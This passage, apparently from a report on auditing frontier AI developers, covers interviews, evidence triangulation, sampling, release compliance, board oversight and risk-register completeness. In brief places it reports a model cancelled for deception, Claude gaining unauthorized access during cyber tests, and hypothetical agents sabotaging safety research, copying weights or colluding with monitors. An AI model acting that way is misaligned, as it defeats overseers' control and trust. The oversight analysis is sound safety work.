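The auditor begins with an open question, such as how this customer came to have no filter, and lets the person tell the story. "Did you follow the policy?" is a poor opening question because nearly everyone will answer yes. Follow-up questions establish how the person knows each part of the story and who else was there. The auditor shows the approval form only after this, because someone who sees it first will tend to explain the form, and the auditor may never learn that the person had not seen it before.

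Interviews work best alongside other evidence. The fifteen or so people METR interviewed at Anthropic couldn't speak for the whole company, but interviewees can explain what the internal data mean and suggest where else to look.

Employees also need protection. They are unlikely to speak with the candor that Homewood and colleagues hope for if a manager is in the room. Company lawyers should stay out too, since they represent the company and not the employee. ISO's guidelines allow observers to accompany the audit team, so the auditor and the company need to agree in advance that no manager or company lawyer will attend interviews as an observer. If the company is worried about secrets, it can give interviewees written instructions beforehand.

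The auditor should keep the interview notes off the company's systems and leave names out of the report. Interviewing a few more people than necessary makes it harder for managers to guess who complained. In a team of four, managers may guess anyway, so the auditor should warn people of this before interviewing them.

Recent events at OpenAI show why staff might hesitate to speak openly to auditors. In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom the company had just dismissed, published an open letter to its safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and they denied having leaked information to the press. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing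 of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who believe that talking to outsiders is risky will probably give auditors short, safe answers.

### When testimony and records conflict

Auditors compare different kinds of evidence about the same point, which is called triangulation. In the biology example, suppose the head of safeguards remembers approving the exemption on March 1, and the form has that date on it. The engineer remembers turning off the filter before there was any paperwork. The system log shows that the filter was turned off on March 2, and the form's version history shows that the form was created on March 9.

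The manager's memory may not independently support the form, because the manager may simply be remembering what the form says. The log and the version history deserve more weight because software created them automatically at the time. The auditor should still go back to the manager for an explanation, since the manager might have approved the exemption by phone on March 1 and filled in the form later. A March 1 message to the engineer saying "go ahead, as discussed" would support that account.

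Auditors generally give more weight to firsthand accounts than to secondhand ones, and to records from the time than to later recollections. They also consider who benefits from an account, so an admission by the person responsible is usually more convincing than a denial. The number of witnesses matters less than whether they are independent, because five people who heard the same story from one manager count as one source.

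Records aren't always more reliable than testimony. A log may show which account changed a setting, while a witness knows that six engineers shared that account. If the auditor can't resolve a conflict, the report should give both versions, explain what evidence is missing and limit the conclusion accordingly.

The auditor then writes a finding that states the criterion, the evidence and the gap between them. The criterion is the rule requiring written approval before an exemption takes effect. The evidence is the log, the version history, the message and the two interviews. The gap is that the customer had unfiltered access for seven days before anyone put the approval in writing. This is a nonconformity, though a less serious one than if nobody had approved the exemption. The false date on the form needs a separate finding.

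Under ISO's guidelines, the auditor reaches an overall conclusion only after considering all the findings and the audit's objectives. The company can then correct factual errors at a closing meeting, but it should not be able to veto the auditor's judgment there. After the report, the auditor checks whether the company has fixed the problem, perhaps by changing the software so that engineers can't turn off the filter until the form is complete.

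### What a sample can show

A walkthrough shows how the process worked once. To estimate how often it fails, the auditor needs a sample. Suppose the developer granted 800 exemptions last year, and the auditor picks 59 at random and finds that all had written approval in time. If 5 percent of approvals had been late, each one in the sample would have had a 95 percent chance of being on time, and the chance that all 59 were on time would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 0.05. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of late approvals is below 5 percent.

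If an auditor examines *n* items and finds no deviations, the upper limit on the deviation rate at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for large samples.

| Items examined, all clean | Upper limit on the deviation rate | What the items might be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | Roughly a year of major releases |
| 12 | 22% | More than three years of major releases |
| 59 | 5% | A sample of filter exemptions |
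| 299 | 1% | A large sample of access requests |

A single deviation among the 59 would raise the upper limit on the deviation rate from 5 percent to about 7.8 percent. The auditor would need a sample of 93 to allow for one deviation and still claim a rate below 5 percent. The auditor must choose the sample size in advance, because adding items until the result looks acceptable invalidates the stated confidence level.

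The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every deviation. An auditor who notices only half of them can put the limit no lower than about 10 percent. The list from which the auditor draws the sample must also be complete. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. A compliance auditor in the same position would have to ask the company for the list, and could watch an employee run the search that produces it as a precaution.

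Even a valid result may not be reassuring, because a rate just under 5 percent would still allow 39 late approvals among the 800 exemptions. That might be tolerable for routine paperwork but not for access to dangerous biology.

Major releases are too few and too important to sample, so the auditor should examine every one in full. If all of the last twelve followed the rules, there is no sampling uncertainty about those twelve, but the 22 percent limit still applies to the developer's underlying breach rate. A developer that broke its rules in one release out of ten on average would have a 28 percent chance of completing twelve releases without a breach.

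That calculation wrongly treats releases as alike. The next model may be more capable, or a rival may be about to release one. In the twelve earlier releases, managers may never have had to choose between following the rules and meeting the launch date. An auditor will learn more about the next release from one past case in which the rules conflicted with managers' other goals than from several in which they didn't.

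### WilmerHale's review of the Altman dismissal

The best-known attempt to reconstruct a decision at an AI developer concerned the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days the company agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

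On December 8, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. OpenAI announced the end of the review in March 2024. WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and advisers to the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It examined complaints about management and governance that had reached the old board, as well as other issues that the firm identified.

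OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. WilmerHale found that they had the discretion to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined it.

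The summary doesn't describe the conduct that led the directors to lose trust in Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, which establishes what the directors believed but not whether they were right. The finding that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal is also about the directors' motives, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's safety process was sound. OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy at the same time, but the summary doesn't connect either to a weakness WilmerHale found.

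Fortune (2024) based its account of the interviews and documents on OpenAI's own blog post. It isn't publicly clear whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* had called this a key question about the review. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that publishing the findings of an internal investigation generally isn't in a company's interest.

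Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in a lawsuit in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo criticizing Altman's conduct. Most or all of its screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to several other people named in the memo, and he called the process rushed. His testimony fits WilmerHale's finding that the board acted without a full inquiry.

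The memo also included a complaint about what Altman had told Murati about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever testified that he knew of the matter only secondhand and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. The complaint may have been wrong, but a reader of the summary would not have learned that one of the disputes about Altman's honesty involved a safety review. A governance auditor would have looked for the review's records and asked the people who ran it.

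WilmerHale interviewed the main participants and had many documents, so it may well have reconstructed the decision accurately. The public can't check its account, and the committee that commissioned the work belonged to the board that had to decide whether to keep Altman. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the former directors WilmerHale interviewed, later made public claims about events at OpenAI that the committee's chairs rejected. Without access to the interviews and documents, outsiders have little basis for judging which side is right.

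### Rehearsed answers, thin minutes and missing records

A company can prepare its staff for interviews, and some preparation is harmless, but it becomes a problem when people repeat an agreed account. Possible signs are that three of them use the same unusual phrase, or that they describe the policy fluently but can't remember what happened on the day. It can help to ask for details that nobody would think to rehearse, such as which file the person opened first or who was late to the meeting, or to ask the person to demonstrate the task. Auditors shouldn't rely on whether someone seems nervous, because people are barely better than chance at detecting lies from a speaker's manner.

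Board minutes are often short because lawyers write or edit them with future lawsuits in mind. They may record only that the directors "discussed" a model's risks. The auditor can ask for the papers the directors received, their notes and earlier drafts of the minutes, although the company may claim privilege over some of these. The auditor can also interview directors separately to check whether they remember the same discussion. The agenda shows how much time the board set aside, and ten minutes is too short to discuss much of a 186-page risk report.

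People make many decisions in chat messages or hallway conversations and record them formally later, if at all. Sutskever sent his memo using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. When a message is gone, the decision may still have left other traces. Calendars show who met, and system logs show when someone changed a setting and from which account. People who received an instruction can say when it came and from whom. If none of this establishes who made the decision, the auditor should report that the company can't show it. The usual remedy is a rule that someone must record any safety decision within a day, along with the reasons and any objections.

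Staff also create or change records after the event, sometimes just to catch up on paperwork. The version history will usually show this, as it did with the exemption form, and backup copies can show what a file contained on an earlier date. The contents can also reveal a late record, as when a risk assessment dated Monday relies on a test that finished on Wednesday. A late record is acceptable evidence if it carries its true date and its author states what they are reconstructing. If the date is false, the auditor should find out who chose it and check other records from the same person or team. The auditor may also need to recheck the original 59 exemptions if they accepted the dates on the forms without comparing them with the log.

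## Can an auditor tell whether a release followed the developer's own rules?

An auditor who has worked out how a release happened can compare it with the developer's own rules. The comparison is fairly easy when a rule requires a particular person to produce a particular document by a particular date, but much harder when a rule requires safeguards to be "sufficient", or when the developer changed the rule shortly before the release.

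### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI promised changes to it in August 2026 but doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), from November, still uses the same risk categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

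| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | In-house experts, with comments from other staff and usually from outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms |
| Who approves? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
| Who else can block or reverse the decision? | The board and the trust, if the case relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models | The board |
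| What do directors or trustees receive? | The approved risk report, the decision and staff comments; the trust also gets regular briefings | A view of the process, and any report they ask for |
| Which other staff see the evidence? | At least 200 see the unredacted risk report | Any employee can request a summary of the results and the group's advice |

OpenAI's framework allows the leadership to decide on a release without the advisory group's participation, so that the group can't "filibuster". An auditor who found that the chief executive had released a model against the group's advice should tell the directors, but couldn't call it a breach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends taking this power away from the leadership.

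Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to audit. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, found it unclear which body at the company could stop a release independently of executives. It recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and set out who has authority to decide. Until the company does so, an auditor would have to work out from internal documents who was supposed to approve a release before checking whether they did.

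### Testing one release

Suppose a developer released a model on June 12. The auditor lists the conditions in its policy and finds a dated record for each.

| Condition in the policy | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff run all 20 danger tests before release and repeat them after any "significant change"; the safety group decides doubtful cases | All 20 tests on version A by June 5; three tests on version B on June 8 | Unclear |
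| Outside testers get 14 days to attack the safeguards, unless the head of safety waives this in writing | A waiver of June 1 reduces it to nine days and gives a reason | Conforms |
| The safety group gives written advice before the chief executive decides | Advice on the morning of June 9, approval that evening | Conforms |
| The company meets every condition of the approval before release | It met one condition on June 14 | Nonconformity |
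| The board's safety committee receives the full reports and any waivers before release | Five slides on June 11, with no mention of the waiver | Nonconformity |

The auditor compares the fingerprints of the tested model and the released model to check that they are the same model. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Here the fingerprints differ because, after testing version A, engineers trained it for two more days so that it would refuse fewer harmless questions, and the company released the result as version B.

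A developer can have good reason to test a different version of a model from the one it releases. OpenAI's framework calls for testing dangerous abilities on a version that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. In that case the auditor needs a record of how the tested version differs from the public one. Confirming that the two versions match isn't enough either, because new instructions or extra tools can make the same model more dangerous.

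The auditor next uses the testing software's timestamps to check that the results came before the approval. The company's own results did, but the outside testers were still working on June 9. The chief executive therefore approved the release on condition that the testers either found no way around the biology filter or confirmed that engineers had fixed any they found. They found one on June 10. Engineers changed the filter the next day, but the testers didn't confirm the fix until June 14. For two days the public could use a model whose main biology safeguard had failed its last test. The auditor would probably grade this as major, because nothing in the release process prevented a launch while a condition was unmet.

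The waiver follows the developer's rules, but the auditor should ask for all the waivers from the past year. If the head of safety has shortened the outside tests for every release, the company isn't applying its 14-day rule in practice.

The board papers are a more serious problem than a missing attachment. One of the five slides described testing as complete a day after the outside testers had reported a way around the filter. The auditor should find out who wrote the slide and whether they had seen the testers' report.

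The policy doesn't define "significant change", so it's unclear whether version B needed all 20 tests. The engineer in charge thinks two days of training to reduce refusals was plainly a minor change. A biologist on the testing team disagrees, because a model that refuses less may also give more help with weapons. The auditor finds that the company repeated every test after a similar change the previous fall, which supports the biologist's view, although one precedent doesn't establish a rule.

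The auditor can still find a nonconformity, probably a minor one, whatever "significant" means, because the safety group was supposed to decide doubtful cases and nobody asked it to. On the retest itself, the auditor should report that they couldn't determine whether the company complied, and recommend a definition of "significant", such as any further training. The auditor should also ask the company to run the other 17 tests on version B now. If one of them shows a dangerous ability that the company had missed, the finding becomes major. Clean results would be reassuring, but they wouldn't show that staff had a good reason to skip the tests in June.

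### Disputes over whether developers kept their rules

Few real cases get this kind of examination. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves or from critics reading public documents.

Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page four shortfalls that it disclosed in October 2024. It finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It replaced some test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, which it thought was ambiguous on this point. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale.

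Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It extended the deadline to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed testing, and dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet measure it reliably. It also began tracking gaps in its tests. The three-day delay is trivial, and the disclosure suggests Anthropic was willing to look for its own mistakes. But the company chose which shortfalls to report, judged their severity and then relaxed two of the rules. An outside auditor could have checked whether the weaker test methods had affected any result.

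In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of a more serious breach, releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability, and the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such models. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but not in its list of required safeguards. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the Midas Project's is closer to the text.

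The same group complained in September about GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long sections on alignment and monitoring, with outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Those results are relevant to loss of control, but OpenAI's governance framework defines three tiers of that risk, so an auditor would also look for a document that placed Astra in one of them and explained why. OpenAI could point out that the framework describes most of the tiers as exploratory.

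Astra's development also raises a compliance question. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. When a model reaches that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development, but the word in the framework is "halt".

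Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, though some Astra training met the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

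OpenAI can reasonably argue that being unable to rule out a Critical rating isn't the same as giving one, and it may already have specified the necessary controls by August 7. But its governance framework gives examples of caution in which the company treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. An auditor could probably settle this by asking for the document that set the Critical standard. If the document is dated August 6, OpenAI probably complied. If it is dated August 20, the auditor should check the computing logs for Astra training before that date.

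Another dispute is over whether people named in the rules were still doing their jobs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. An auditor could compare staff lists and work assignments from June and August to see who was right, or whether the team had kept its name but lost most of its work.

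### Vague rules

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An auditor can confirm that the Safety Advisory Group received the required reports and found the safeguards sufficient, but the framework contains no standard the auditor could use to show that this finding was wrong.

Anthropic has deliberately made its rules vaguer. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls required at each level of capability, which the company came to think was too rigid. In version 3.4, it instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what a good risk assessment is. This change may lead to better decisions, because engineers can respond to dangers that the policy's writers didn't foresee, but it also makes a breach much harder to prove.

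Auditors can partly compensate for a vague rule by asking how the company interpreted it before the release. At Anthropic, interpreting the policy is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties, so there should be records of the harder cases. The auditor can check whether the officer chose an interpretation before or after seeing the test results, and whether the company applied it to its other models too. An interpretation that first appears in a reply to the auditor deserves little weight.

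A company can also do more than its rules clearly require. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that in September 2026 OpenAI canceled the model's October release after it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no pass mark for honesty. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, an auditor checking whether it had followed the framework might have found no violation.

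### Changing the rules before a release

A developer that can't meet one of its rules can sometimes change the rule. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may well be right, but an auditor who read only the new version wouldn't know to ask whether the company's security would have met the old one.

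*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges. A decision to continue training could therefore have breached Anthropic's policy in January but complied with it in March.

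An auditor can also test whether the developer followed its procedure for changing the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and the leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore approve both a release and the rule change that permits it, although the board can reverse either. When OpenAI makes important changes to its governance framework, it presents them to the board's safety committee and has up to 30 days to publish them with reasons, so outsiders might learn of a change only after the company has released a model under it.

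OpenAI's rules also let it lower its safeguards without an amendment if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. An auditor can easily check the announcement but would need evidence about the rival to check the rest.

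For each amendment, the auditor should find out who proposed it, what test results they had seen and whether the right body approved it. If a release followed soon afterward, the auditor should also report whether the model would have met the old rule. On July 8, 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research. Under the new wording, a model wouldn't cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR's review of the next risk report covered the models Anthropic had a week after the revision. Anthropic said the threshold had proved difficult to define, and in November it announced that it had met the threshold anyway, so there is no sign that it made the change to avoid a result. An auditor would still want to know whether the July models would have crossed the threshold under the June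 wording.

An auditor can also check whether required reviews took place. OpenAI committed to reviewing its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, so there should be a record of a review by April 2026, even if the company made no changes.

### What the board knows and does

Directors can act as a check on executives only if they are independent enough to disagree with them. When OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024, the members included the company's chief scientist and head of security (Carrier Management, 2024), so executives were helping to oversee their own work. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, whose appointment also gave it technical expertise. An auditor should ask whether the other members can question a test result themselves or depend on Kolter and management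 to explain it.

According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors also have an unusual legal duty to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. If the minutes showed directors discussing lost revenue before approving a risky release, an auditor would have good reason to investigate whether they had breached this duty.

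When outside experts review one of Anthropic's risk reports, they get it within a week of when the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment. The directors may therefore see the report well before the experts' criticisms. Anthropic wants to complete outside reviews before the board considers the report, and may later require this. The policy doesn't provide for a separate board paper on each release. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewer.

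A board may also not hear about a problem. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to approve such tests but had not reviewed this one beforehand. Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that it had used the model, then confirmed it and said the safety board had later approved the test. OpenAI's directors learned of the test late, reportedly from an employee. An auditor who read only their minutes would have found no discussion of the test and so no sign of a problem.

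To judge whether a board has any influence, the auditor can compare management's first release plan with the final one and trace what happened to each question the directors asked. A director whose request for one more test delayed a launch by a week has changed a decision, even if the board never voted against anything. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an example of its directors delaying or changing a release for safety reasons. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra might be one, but *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes the explanation to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones. An auditor would need the committee's papers to learn whether the directors helped make that decision or heard about it afterward.

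## Can an auditor tell whether a risk register is missing a catastrophic risk?

An auditor can sometimes show that a risk register is missing a particular catastrophic risk, but can't show that it includes every one. If nobody at the company has written down a danger, directors can't ask about it, and staff won't test for it or set a threshold for it.

### What an entry contains

The table gives an invented register entry for one catastrophic risk.

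| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A criminal group uses the model to shut down a regional power grid in winter |
| Cause | The model can find unknown flaws in grid software, and users can get around the filter on hacking requests |
| Owner | Head of cyber safeguards |
| Likelihood before controls | 2% a year, the median of five outside experts' estimates, which ranged from 0.3% to 6% |
| Severity | 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, from the company's study of past winter blackouts |
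| Controls | Filter on hacking requests, identity checks on security customers, account monitoring |
| Residual risk | 0.4% a year, because the controls stopped four out of five attempts in testing |
| Triggers for review | The model solves 60% of test tasks on grid software; testers get around the filter; a customer attacks a utility |

An auditor can check most of this by asking the five experts what they were told and rerunning the tests. The residual risk estimate is wrong, because a criminal group that fails once can try again. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, a group that made ten attempts would succeed at least once 89 percent of the time. The controls would then reduce the risk only from 2 percent to about 1.8 percent.

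In their February 2025 framework, Campos and colleagues tie each danger signal to a minimum standard for the safeguards. If the model in the example solved 60 percent of the grid tasks, the filter might have to stop 99 percent of attempts, and the developer would have to pause development until it did. Campos and colleagues want developers to identify known risks and set these limits before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure. An auditor can therefore check whether the grid entry existed before training began. Ziosi and colleagues add that a register should record its scope and assumptions, the methods staff used to find risks, and every change.

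No frontier developer appears to have published a register like this, so outsiders don't know whether any company keeps one. The closest public document may be Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which divides the danger from misalignment into specific pathways and assesses each one. In about two pages of the report, Anthropic also argues that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which is a claim about completeness. But a risk report covers the dangers a company has decided to write about, while a register should also include those it has closed or considers minor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that none of twelve developers' published frameworks committed the company to a process for finding new kinds of risk, although developers may do more internally than they publish.

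### Looking for missing entries

A register is harder to audit for completeness than for accuracy because the evidence of a missing entry is outside the register. To check the filter exemptions, the auditor could compare the approval forms with a log of every customer who had no filter. Nobody has a log of every way an AI model could cause a catastrophe, so the auditor has to use several incomplete substitutes.

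The cheapest is a list that somebody else has written. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, names four risks that developers who sign it must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision makers

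Signatories also have to compile a list of other possible risks, which an auditor can ask to see. To help with this, the Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that can make a model dangerous, and the auditor can combine them. For example, an auditor who combines a tendency to collude with other models and weak human oversight can check whether the register covers a model that colludes with the model monitoring it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares developers' frameworks with the Code in a similar way, but uses only public documents.

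The auditor can also compare the register with a published collection of risks, such as the AI Risk Repository. Campos and colleagues would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer would have to record why. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded self-replicating AI from its framework because research on the subject was immature. That reason wouldn't meet Campos and colleagues' standard, because immature research doesn't show that scientists agree the risk is negligible.

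Published lists of risks can be out of date, and a long list can look complete when it isn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added harmful manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication to their frameworks only in 2025. An auditor who compared one company's register with its rivals' frameworks in 2024 might not have noticed that these risks were missing.

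Incidents are a better test of whether the register matches what happens. The auditor samples recent incidents and near misses (events that could have become serious but didn't) and checks whether the register described the cause of each one before it happened. Auditors would have many incidents to sample, since OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026 (Mills, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026). For example, when Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, an auditor could have checked whether Anthropic's register already included the risk of a model reaching outside its test environment.

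The auditor should be strict about what counts as a match. An entry called "unexpected model behavior" would cover almost any incident, so it should count only if its controls were meant to prevent that kind of incident. A harmless incident with no matching entry can still be a serious finding, because a more capable model could do much more damage in the same way. But an auditor can learn little from incidents about catastrophes that have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues warn that public incident databases rely mostly on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the events that attracted attention, which aren't necessarily the most probable or severe.

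Specialists may know about dangers that haven't yet caused an incident. The auditor could separately ask a virologist, a security engineer and someone who runs the company's internal agents to describe the worst thing its models could plausibly cause in the next two years. They should answer before looking at the register, because someone who has just read 50 entries will probably suggest variations on them. If two specialists independently name the same danger and it isn't in the register, the company needs a very good explanation.

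A more expensive test is to have an independent team identify the risks without seeing the register. Ziosi and colleagues describe several techniques from other industries that the team could use. One, HAZOP, applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system. When the team examines the monitoring of AI agents, "no" might prompt it to ask what happens if monitoring stops for a weekend, and "more" might prompt it to ask what happens if the agents produce more logs than the monitor can read. The team can also start with a disaster and work backward to possible causes. These methods are less reliable for dangers that arise from complicated interactions, such as several developers racing each other.

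The team can find further dangers by experimenting with the model itself. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only if it had learned the relevant science in training. That assumption fails once users can give the model a stack of research papers, so the developer has to reassess the risk.

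Finally, the auditor compares old versions of the register to see what has disappeared. Staff may have closed an entry on self-replication in 2025 because the models of the time couldn't do it, then failed to reopen it when a more capable model arrived. Merging entries can also hide a risk. If staff combined "agent sabotages safety research" and "agent copies its own weights" under "misalignment", with controls only against copying, nobody would be managing the risk of sabotage. For each closed or merged entry, the auditor should ask who approved the change, on what evidence, and whether the reason still applies.

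### Estimating how many risks nobody has listed

An auditor can also use an independent team's list to roughly estimate how many risks are on neither list. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching animals, marking them and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the register has 50 risks, and the team lists 40, of which 25 are also in the register. The team has found half of the register's risks. If it has also found half of all the risks that exist, its 40 must be half of the total, so the total is 80. In general, the estimate is

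*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (50 × 40) / 25 = 80,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the overlap. Together the lists cover 50 + 40 − 25 = 65 different risks, so about 15 are unseen. The register is missing about 30: the 15 that only the team found and the 15 that nobody did. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone could put the number of unseen risks anywhere from about 2 to 27, using the usual 95 percent range.

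The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every risk is equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true. If the team and the company's staff had worked from the same published taxonomy, the overlap might have been 32 instead of 25. The estimated total would then fall to about 63, with only 4 or 5 unseen, and the register would seem more complete because both groups had used the same list.

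The effect is similar when some risks are easier to find than others. Suppose there are really 100 risks, 40 well known and 60 obscure.

| | Well known | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risks | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| In the register | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| On the team's list | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| On both lists | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| On neither list | 3 | 32 | 35 |

The auditor sees the same 50, 40 and 25 as before and again estimates 80 risks, with 15 unseen. But 35 are actually unseen, nearly all of them obscure. If there were another 50 that neither group could imagine, the estimate would still be 80. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) describes the same problem when two people search for research papers. If some papers are much harder to find than others, both people will think their search was better than it was.

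Software engineers have tested the method on documents with known faults. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used the results of NASA professionals' searches for defects in software requirements. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults when its assumptions didn't hold. A register and one independent team amount to only two searches, so an auditor who wanted a better estimate would need at least two more teams, preferably with different training and sources, and a version of the method that allows for some risks being harder to find.

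The estimate can also be too high. If the register has "theft of model weights" and the team writes "insider sells the model", an auditor who counts these as different risks will find less overlap and estimate a higher total. The auditor should therefore set the rules for matching entries before seeing the result. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides risks, which don't come in natural units as animals do.

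It would be a mistake to report "15 unseen risks" as a measurement.

The 15 risks that only the team found are more useful because the auditor can examine each one and ask why the company missed it. One catastrophic risk among them would matter more than the other 14 combined.

### Rating risks that have never happened

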